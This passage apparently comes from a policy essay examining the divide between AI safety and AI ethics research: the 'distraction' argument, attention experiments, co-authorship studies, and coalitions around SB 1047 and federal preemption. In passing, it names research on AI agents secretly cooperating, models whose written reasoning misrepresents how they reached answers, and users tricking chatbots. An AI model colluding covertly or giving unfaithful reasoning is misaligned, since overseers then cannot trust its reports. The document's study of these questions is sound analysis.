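The institute also thinks that both kinds of talk affect who counts as an expert. Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have had to fight facial recognition in schools. When people discuss a coming transformation of all work, those who build AI seem best qualified to speak, and workers are seen as its casualties rather than as experts on their own jobs.

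Part of this case is out of date. To show that the companies exaggerate, the institute cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. AI has become far more capable since then, so it is harder to dismiss the companies' claims as marketing. The point about expertise does not depend on AI being weak, because nurses' knowledge of a hospital ward matters more as AI becomes able to do more there.

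James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, puts more weight on motive. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that executives who warn of catastrophe cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment and little regulation. O'Sullivan's best example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. The episode is good evidence about who controlled OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that warnings about superintelligence led governments to regulate the company lightly.

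Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, makes a similar charge. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) quotes her as saying that a few companies are amassing unprecedented economic and computing power while "science-fiction scenarios" occupy the public. El Louadi adds that the public may come to accept present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse. El Louadi also describes generative models as narrow, which is no longer fair.

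Companies have used the distraction argument too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. One of Richards's co-authors is a vice-president at Google. A firm can profit from seeming to hold a dangerous power or from telling regulators that the danger is imaginary, so we can't infer much from a message's usefulness to a company about whether it is true or what other concerns it displaces.

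### Replies from philosophers

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), seven scholars who are mostly philosophers, set the argument out in premises so that they could test it. One premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist. Another is that these effects, if real, distract from present harms.

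They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they are also prominent in policy for other industries, and tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

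Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They accept that there may be some distraction, since the two concerns can lead developers to do different work. A developer worried about present harms might remove biased and toxic material from a model's training data, while one worried about loss of control might consider that useless. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

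Their doubts about causation are well founded, but a lack of evidence for an effect does not show that there was none. Newsom's signatures show that a state can act on deepfakes while its politicians argue about catastrophe, but not how many more bills on present harms California would have passed without that argument. The four effects are also mostly about companies and politicians exploiting fear, whereas Richards and colleagues argue that attention and resources are scarce, which would be a problem even if everyone involved were sincere. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention and resources are not *always* in fixed supply, and that concern about existential risk may even increase attention to other risks, though they call the evidence for this only suggestive.

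Both sides cite the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues note that it addressed bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan notes that its most forceful obligations fell on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government. Both descriptions are accurate. O'Sullivan's is the better guide to the administration's priorities, because an obligation places a greater burden on a company than a mention does. But this does not show that the sections on civil rights would have been stronger if nobody had worried about large models.

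Another reply is that organisations routinely manage different kinds of risk at once. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, imagine a chemicals firm that faces spills today and, in the longer run, the end of its carbon-intensive business, and competent managers would plan for both. They would place AI's dangers on a grid of likelihood against impact, with extinction as unlikely but extremely severe and discrimination as less severe but almost certain. An organisation can then choose to tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. This gives the two sides specific choices to argue about. A critic could accept that extinction belongs on the grid and still say that society should tolerate the risk for now.

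Sætra and Danaher recognise that some critics would refuse to draw the grid. Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", has said that people who worry about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Critics who think that choosing which risks to count is a use of power would concede the point in dispute by accepting a shared grid. The chemicals firm also has one board and one budget, whereas nobody allocates the world's attention to AI. So even if a sensible person could attend to both kinds of risk, a parliament or a newspaper might not.

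### Experiments on attention

The version of the argument that concerns public attention is the easiest to test. In 2024 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

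They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

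If the distraction argument is right, people who read about extinction should worry less about bias, misinformation and job losses than people who read nothing. The table gives the difference between those two groups. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of the existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
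|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
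| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm. Only one of the seven results on immediate harm suggests that the headlines distracted people from it. In the second experiment, its perceived impact fell by 0.42, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The published figures imply that the effect in the third experiment was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so any distraction was probably very small. Every group in the third experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

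The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe more carefully as no *consistent* evidence of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on a forum for safety researchers, goes further and says that reading about existential risk clearly increased concern about immediate harms. The first experiment supports that, but the others do not reliably repeat it. A commenter on the post points out that the experiments also leave open whether worry about present harms reduces worry about extinction. The post itself complains that the politics of AI ethics has turned American officials against the word "safety".

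Arvind Narayanan, who developed the idea of AI as normal technology with Sayash Kapoor, responded by admitting having been wrong about the distraction argument, a change of position made more than a year before the paper appeared. Narayanan distinguished distraction among individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy, and thought that neither had occurred. In Narayanan's view, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other's efforts since the 2023 executive order, despite their reluctance to work together. The admission carries some weight because Narayanan has no sympathy for forecasts of doom, but the claim about coalitions is one observer's judgement.

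Later experiments have not tested distraction directly. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed surveys that 815 Americans completed before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. Some texts described AI in human terms, as something that thinks and decides, and others described the same systems without such language. The choice of wording had little or no immediate effect on people's views about loss of control, lost jobs, responsibility for harm or the value of safety testing. A separate group of 97 read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views changed substantially.

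This bears on the claim that talk of extinction works as advertising. Critics often object to language that makes software sound like a person, but reading such language once seems to have much less effect than an explicit warning. Hou and colleagues note that small effects could still build up over years of exposure. They did not ask whether the warnings made anyone less concerned about bias or surveillance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did not ask this either. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 about extinction risk and how much priority it deserved.

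### Money and legislators' time

Survey participants can rate every harm nine out of ten, but funders and legislators have to choose. A foundation cannot give the same $10 million to two causes, and a committee that spends its only free afternoon on rogue AI cannot also hold a hearing on software that screens job applicants. Hoes and Gilardi had people rank harms in their earlier experiments, but the paper's test of distraction relies on separate ratings. They also measured opinions minutes after people had read a few headlines, whereas legislators hear from lobbyists, constituents and staff for months. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, therefore treats their result as evidence against distraction in individuals and regards the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

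Money is the hardest case to judge because it can come from different places. O'Sullivan points out that philanthropists in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, have put large sums into AI safety, supported university institutes and encouraged sympathisers to take government jobs. This probably helped set the agenda, particularly in Britain, where the government's Frontier AI Taskforce included people with links to the movement. Whether the funding took money from anyone else depends on what the donors would otherwise have done with it. Research on biased software lost nothing if they would have given the money to global health, but it did lose if a university moved a post from that research to AI safety.

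Swoboda and colleagues cite stable or rising internet searches for AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on present harms. These trends rule out a collapse in attention to present harms, but interest in all AI topics grew enormously after ChatGPT appeared. Funding for AI ethics could have risen by less than it would have without the alarm about extinction. A better test would track funders or legislative committees with fixed money or time, and compare those that took up existential risk with similar ones that did not. Neither the experiments nor the philosophical replies include such a comparison.

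Extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, conclude that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not relate stories of extinction to their own lives. If so, such campaigns are unlikely to have taken many activists from other causes, though they could still have influenced a minister or a wealthy donor.

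### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers that appeared at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labeled papers that matched only safety keywords "pure safety", those that matched only ethics keywords "pure ethics", and the rest "mixed". They labeled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

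Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. They measured *homophily*, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of links that join two authors of the same kind. That share was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers.

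The overall figure is higher than both of its parts because a link between the fields counts against each field separately but only once in the total. For every 100 such links, the percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, are within a field. If these authors had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the links would have been within a field, so the separation is real.

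This arithmetic leaves no room for links to mixed authors, yet they are the largest group in the network, with 2,328 people, or 51 per cent. By definition, a pure safety author has no paper that matches an ethics keyword and a pure ethics author has none that matches a safety keyword, so the two could never have written a paper together. Some of the people on either end of the cross-field links must therefore be mixed by the strict definition, but Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they sorted them. The 83.1 per cent figure assumes two kinds of researcher, although about half of the researchers in the network have used the vocabulary of both.

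The keywords blur the boundary between safety and ethics. "Explainability", "honesty" and "testing" are on the safety list, while "transparency" and "human-in-the-loop" are on the ethics list. A paper on how to explain a refused loan to the applicant could count as pure safety if "explainability" were its only match. In a trial on papers whose subject Roytburg and Miller already knew, the keywords found 91 per cent of safety papers and 80 per cent of ethics papers, but they also matched about half of the irrelevant ones. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, but the remaining papers kept the labels that the keywords had given them.

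The study's other well-known result is that a small share of researchers links the two fields. Suppose a fairness researcher has written a paper with a statistician, who has written another with someone who studies deceptive AI. The shortest path between the fairness researcher and the deception researcher runs through the statistician. According to the abstract, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of all such connections, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics.

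Most of this concentration arises because a few people in any science have a great many co-authors, so it is weak evidence of a fragile connection between two hostile camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random and kept the links as they were, the top 5 per cent still carried 86.4 per cent of the paths. The evidence of fragility has the same weakness. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the share of paths that ran through the top 1 per cent from 58 per cent to zero, but the share also fell to zero with shuffled labels.

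The two fields appear moderately far apart on a third measure, the share of researcher pairs connected by a path of five steps or fewer. That share is 16.9 per cent for pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, against the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were assigned at random. It is 23.6 per cent for two safety researchers but only 15.0 per cent for two ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. At seven steps, the gap between the fields is no longer statistically significant.

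### What the papers are about

Another study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compared the subjects of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the FAccT and AIES conferences up to July 2025. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the safety papers come from an earlier review and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up detailed lists of risks and remedies, and one of them read every title and abstract and assigned up to three categories to each paper.

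Ethics and safety researchers each study some risks that the other group barely covers. Ethics researchers study software that manages employees, data collection without consent, the unequal effects of AI on the climate, and automated decisions that people have no way to challenge. Only safety researchers pay much attention to outsiders who maliciously tamper with an AI agent's reward signals, AI that improves its own design, AI agents that secretly cooperate, or models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system will affect in their research, which safety researchers almost never do.

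The fields share more than their quarrels would suggest, though often for different reasons.

| Shared problem | What ethics researchers mostly want to know | What safety researchers mostly want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Systems nobody can interpret | How to give people explanations they can use when a system fails | How to see inside a model and prevent the failure |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Whether outcomes are fair | Whether a model is robust, open to misuse or hard to control |
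| Weak governance | Who is liable and accountable | How to keep a system reliable throughout its life |
| Undisclosed training data | Where the data came from, and whether it includes copyrighted or abusive material | What a model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Conditions that change after training | Whether the system stays fair | Whether its performance declines |

Both fields also study malicious use and the mistakes that follow when developers misunderstand what a system needs to do. Their remedies overlap most strikingly in methods for learning what people value and building it into AI.

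Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then tested whether the fields were growing closer. They used a language model to turn each abstract into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so texts on similar subjects have similar lists. The two sets of papers became more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers grew more similar to the average ethics paper. Ethics papers did not shift towards safety in the same way.

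The change may partly reflect style. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers increasingly write with AI tools, which make their prose more uniform, and an embedding can reflect wording as well as subject. But this would probably have moved both fields closer together, so the one-sided movement is some reason to think that the subjects changed too. Any convergence before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would be stronger evidence, since few researchers had such tools then.

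The categories also depend on the judgement of a single annotator, so nobody can tell how often a second reader would have disagreed. The coders who classified harms to children for Jiao and colleagues disagreed fairly often. The annotator was also one of two authors who argue that the fields should cooperate, which could have biased the labels. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reduced this risk by shuffling the papers and the list of categories, but whether a paper about misleading explanations belongs with "interpretability" remains a matter of judgement. They also left out sociotechnical AI safety, a new field that tries to bring social science into safety research, because it was unclear what the term covered. Some of the work most likely to connect the fields is therefore missing.

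### Separate colleagues, similar subjects

One study found that researchers mostly keep to their own field, and the other found that the topics they study are converging. Both can be right, because people can study the same problem without working together. A team at an AI company may test whether users can trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, while a university team tests whether users can trick it into producing racist abuse. Their abstracts would look alike and have similar embeddings. But if the first team recruits from machine-learning laboratories and the second from law and sociology departments, they may have no co-author in common.

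Another difference is that Roytburg and Miller combined six years of papers into one network, which cannot show whether collaboration was rising or falling, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared subjects year by year. Researchers tend to keep working with the colleagues they trained with, so new collaborations might follow the new subjects after a delay. If they do not, one field will probably rediscover what the other already knows.

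Neither study measured money, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over funding and attention. The overlap between the two concerns still matters for the distraction argument, because how much they compete depends on which projects are funded. A grant for research on interpreting models could help both someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan and someone who fears that a model is hiding its aims. A grant for work on AI agents that secretly cooperate would do little for the loan applicant.

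Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways researchers handle the divide. In *radical confrontation*, each side tries to discredit the other. This can expose hidden assumptions, but it often turns into personal attacks that drive newcomers away. In *disengagement*, people say they would rather get on with the technical work, but their disagreements about power and evidence remain. In *compartmentalised coexistence*, the two sides share a conference or a committee but divide the subject, so that one group takes fairness and the other takes alignment. Neither group may then take up problems that involve both.

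They favour a fourth approach, *critical bridging*, in which researchers state their disagreements openly and work together on specific problems that both sides consider important. For example, a safety group and an ethics group might design an audit of a model together without agreeing on the probability of extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concentrate on shared problems because reconciling communities or moral outlooks would need sociological research that nobody has yet done, especially on AI ethics.

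They also acknowledge that this choice may make confrontation look less useful than it is. Some aims may be incompatible, and a compromise can let a company claim to be ethical or safe without changing what it does. A critic who believes a company uses safety research to avoid regulation has reason to refuse a joint project with its staff, even on a problem they both study.

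## Joint campaigns over who may regulate AI

Unions, privacy groups, civil rights organisations, parents and AI safety organisations have all defended the power of American states to regulate AI, without first agreeing on why AI is dangerous. They have signed many of the same letters to politicians, though they would probably never write a paper together. They may cooperate because a federal ban on state AI laws threatens them all. Such a ban would block both a state's law against cloning singers' voices and its law on catastrophic risk, so musicians and safety campaigners could oppose it together, each to protect their own law. If Congress threatened only the law on voices, the musicians might have to oppose it alone.

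Two earlier campaigns, in Britain and California, began before Congress took up any such ban, so something else must have brought those groups together.

### A protest against the AI Safety Summit

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Three groups coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose member unions represent 5.5 million workers; the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights; and Connected by Data, which wants communities to have more say over data and AI. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists other signatories, including the American union federation AFL-CIO, the European Trade Union Confederation,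 Amnesty International, Privacy International, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla.

The signatories complained that the summit was closed and focused too much on remote existential risks from systems whose makers were trying to shape the rules. They named harms that people already suffered, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair loan decisions and biometric surveillance. The government had left most of these groups out of the summit, which gave them a practical grievance behind the distraction argument.

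That grievance made the letter easy to sign. A union worried about dismissals and a privacy group worried about facial recognition could both demand to be included without deciding whose problem was worse. But the letter could not be the basis for an alliance with AI safety organisations, because its signatories objected to the subject those organisations had wanted governments to discuss. The signatories wrote that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks, which they did not call imaginary. Computer Weekly reported Sunak as saying that existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over yet, but that its consequences would be serious enough to justify the summit's focus.

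### California's bill on catastrophic risk

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Such models would cost at least $100 million to develop, and none was publicly known to exist yet. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early version, which required developers to determine before training such a model whether they could rule out certain hazardous capabilities. These included a model's ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a biological or nuclear weapon, to help cause at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or to do that much damage on its own through acts that would be crimes if a person committed them.

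A developer that could not rule these out could still train the model, but had to secure it against theft, test it and be able to shut down every copy. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

The bill had three sponsors. Two of them, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode Justice (later Encode AI), were worried about catastrophe. The third, Economic Security California Action, a progressive organisation, wanted to spread AI's benefits and reduce the largest companies' control of computing power. It contributed CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blog post that draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, says that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine the two sides' wish lists. The alliance therefore began as a bargain between groups with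 different aims, without a shared opponent in Congress.

Few others joined at first. The committee listed mostly AI safety groups and small technology firms as supporters, along with the state's ironworkers, and business associations as opponents. No major privacy or civil rights organisation appeared on either list. These organisations had other bills to attend to that year, including one that would have required employers and others to assess how automated decision tools affect people. SB 1047 neither helped nor threatened such work, which may be why they ignored it.

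### Why the actors' union joined

SAG-AFTRA, which represents Hollywood actors, stayed out of the debate while the bill was before the legislature. On 9 September, after both houses had passed it, the union wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to sign it. The union's lobbyist first raised the issue of fake pornographic images of its members and called the bill "a measured first step". According to Variety, the union had never before taken a position on AI's risks outside entertainment. Its general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, said that experiencing one danger had led the union to consider others, and asked why the state should not regulate the few systems powerful enough to cause a disaster.

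Other groups supported SB 1047 for similar reasons. The National Organization for Women (NOW), a feminist organisation with about 500,000 members, had campaigned against deepfakes, which the bill did not address. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that the bill was part of a broader effort to hold Big Tech accountable (*Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill*, 2024). The final list of supporters also includes the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the California Federation of Labor Unions (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

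Dean Ball, a policy writer who welcomed the bill's defeat, gave a less flattering explanation. In remarks quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some even dismissed it, and that they would support anything that hurt AI. This was an opponent's description, and Bennett's argument was about catastrophe. The actors also had little to lose, because Newsom was about to sign two bills their union wanted on the use of AI in entertainment. But if Ball was right that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk, then people can support a safety bill without believing the argument behind it.

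### Objections from privacy and open-source groups

The online civil liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) offered to support the bill only if Wiener reduced it to CalCompute. EFF's *S.B. 1047* (2024), a letter to the committee's chair, makes the distraction argument and quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example at length to show how hard it is to certify a model as safe. EFF also objected on privacy grounds, because the bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to collect personal information about their customers, keep records for seven years and show them to the authorities on request. EFF feared that officials could use the bill's shutdown powers against models that people were using legally.

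Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would harm developers of open-source AI, whose models anyone may use and modify, and leave the technology in fewer hands. Legislators faced the choice Richards and colleagues had described in 2023, between guarding against an uncontrollable AI and avoiding monopolies.

The Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that campaigns for disclosure of training data, thought the bill had become too weak. In *California SB 1047*, its founders, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), complained that lobbyists had removed a proposed enforcement agency and that the attorney general could now sue a negligent developer only after harm had occurred. They still hoped the bill would be a foundation for later laws, but worried that legislators would think their work on AI was finished.

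AI companies also split over the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. This second objection resembles the social critics' argument that danger depends on use. Astral Codex Ten replies that a terrorist group that modified a published model would not obey a California law on how to use it. That reply is strong for weapons but weak for hiring or lending, where the users are businesses that a state can inspect.

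After the veto, some safety campaigners considered joining a "popular front" with unions, actors and AI ethics groups. Ball urged them to seek compromise with technology's supporters instead of forming an "unholy alliance". Astral Codex Ten had assumed that the left would refuse such an alliance, but revised that view after socialist magazines published favourable articles. Left-wing critics had suspected safety campaigners of advertising for the AI companies, but the campaigners' public fight with OpenAI, Google and Meta gave the critics some reason to doubt this.

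### The fight over a ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium to a large budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised a letter of protest to House leaders. Its release, *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*, reports more than 140 signatories, and the Tech Oversight Project (2025) reports 141.

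Demand Progress' letter *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) mentions rent-setting software, civil rights violations, cyberattacks and biological weapons in a single sentence. Its signatories said they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill, but were united against preemption. They included Encode AI and the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, had publicly rejected the safety movement's account of AI's dangers two years earlier. Mozilla and the Transparency Coalition also signed, despite their complaints about SB 1047.

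Demand Progress organised further letters as Congress returned to the idea. The table gives some of the signatories of three of them.

| Date and size | Target | Unions | Privacy, civil rights and AI ethics groups | AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2025, more than 140 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | SEIU, American Federation of Teachers, National Nurses United | Electronic Privacy Information Center, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Distributed AI Research Institute | Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
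| 19 November 2025, more than 250 | Preemption in the defence bill | SEIU, American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA | Electronic Privacy Information Center, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Distributed AI Research Institute, AI Now Institute | Encode AI, Alliance for Secure AI |
| 18 June 2026, more than 130 | Three-year preemption in the Obernolte-Trahan draft | SEIU, American Federation of Teachers, Writers Guild of America West | Access Now, Data & Society, AI Now Institute | Alliance for Secure AI |

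These lists understate what the safety organisations did, because several ran their own campaigns. Two days after the first letter, Encode and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy organisation, helped to lead another from 77 advocacy groups (Common Sense Media, 2025). Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that wants stronger rules for advanced AI, helped to organise a letter from state legislators. Its lead signatories were a South Carolina Republican and a South Dakota Democrat (*Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*). The Future of Life Institute signed none of the three letters in the table but joined a separate appeal to the Senate in June 2025.

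Two lists published by the Senate Commerce Committee are some of the clearest evidence of how the alliance worked, and the committee presented the variety of reasons in them as a strength. In *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, Encode wants states to be able to respond to rapidly emerging risks, while the Teamsters union calls the moratorium a disaster for working people. A sequel, *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, includes the conservative Heritage Foundation, which objects that the moratorium would undermine the constitutional role of state legislatures.

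Late in June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn offered a softer version of the moratorium. It would have lasted five years and exempted child safety laws and other general laws, unless they placed an undue or disproportionate burden on AI. Blackburn's home state, Tennessee, had passed the ELVIS Act to protect musicians from unauthorised AI copies of their voices. The exemption might not have saved that act, because it was written to restrain AI and so burdens AI by design. Blackburn then joined three other senators in sponsoring an amendment to delete the moratorium, Gage notes, and the Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

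A vote this lopsided cannot show which opponents mattered most. Forty attorneys general had objected, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, defended states' right to try different rules. Campaigners' letters probably helped senators see how many kinds of law were at risk, but many Republicans had reasons unrelated to AI for protecting state power.

### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Demand Progress sent a letter against this, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), on 19 November and issued a release about it, *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), the next day. The letter repeats much of the May letter and adds a complaint that supporters of preemption were slipping it into a bill on another subject.

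Americans for Responsible Innovation did not sign this time. Instead, it publicised a letter from more than 290 state legislators (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*). On 2 December, organisations that protect whistleblowers sent their own letter about the rights of AI employees who report wrongdoing (Transparency International U.S., *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). The final text of the defence bill, released on 7 December, contained no preemption.

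President Donald Trump was pursuing the same aim without Congress. In a post on 18 November, he said that overregulation by the states threatened economic growth and called for "one Federal Standard". JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported that a draft executive order would create a task force to challenge state AI laws. Members of Congress, including Matsui (2025), objected that the plan would also threaten states' federal funding to make them stop enforcing their laws. Trump issued an order in December that created the AI Litigation Task Force.

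An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. The alliance's breadth helps it less in court than in Congress. A senator may take into account that teachers, actors and evangelical parents all oppose a measure, but a judge has to decide whether a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, regardless of how many groups support it.

### A narrower ban in 2026

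On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) quotes them saying it "isn't a final product". The bill would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though states could still have regulated how people deployed the models. In return, the largest developers would have faced federal transparency rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, could have written rules on audits, and state attorneys general could have enforced the federal requirements.

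The draft was a better offer than a moratorium with nothing in its place, especially for safety organisations that want audits. One can also reasonably argue that AI development is a national matter, since a company trains a model once and sells it in every state. But the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026) said the draft would let AI companies do whatever they wanted with impunity.

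The third Demand Progress letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), concedes that some of the draft's provisions are worthwhile but says Congress could pass them separately. Its main argument is that nobody can cleanly separate development from deployment. The signatories write that if a state forbids chatbots to explain how to build a biological weapon, a company can comply only by training its model differently, so it could call the law a regulation of development. They add that critics of a California bill on children's chatbots had already complained that it would force companies to change how they trained models.

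The claim that training is the *only* way to comply is too strong, since companies can also filter answers or restrict who uses a model. It is also hard to reconcile with the social critics' earlier arguments. In 2024 EFF used the phishing example to argue that developers could not build safety into a model. In 2026 the AI Now Institute and several unions, but not EFF, signed a letter that treats training as the stage where most safety work happens and cites the AI companies' own safety frameworks as evidence. People defending a law will use the technical explanation when it helps, even if they usually prefer the political one.

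The letter's second argument does not depend on training being the only method. The signatories expect companies to claim in court that nearly every state AI law regulates development. An attorney general with a small budget might not enforce a law if doing so meant years of litigation against some of the world's richest companies, so preemption could weaken even laws that it did not legally forbid.

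Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute did not sign, but that does not mean they supported the draft. Two days earlier, 203 legislators from 42 states had written to Congress opposing it (Office of Senator Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026), and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the legislators' letter.

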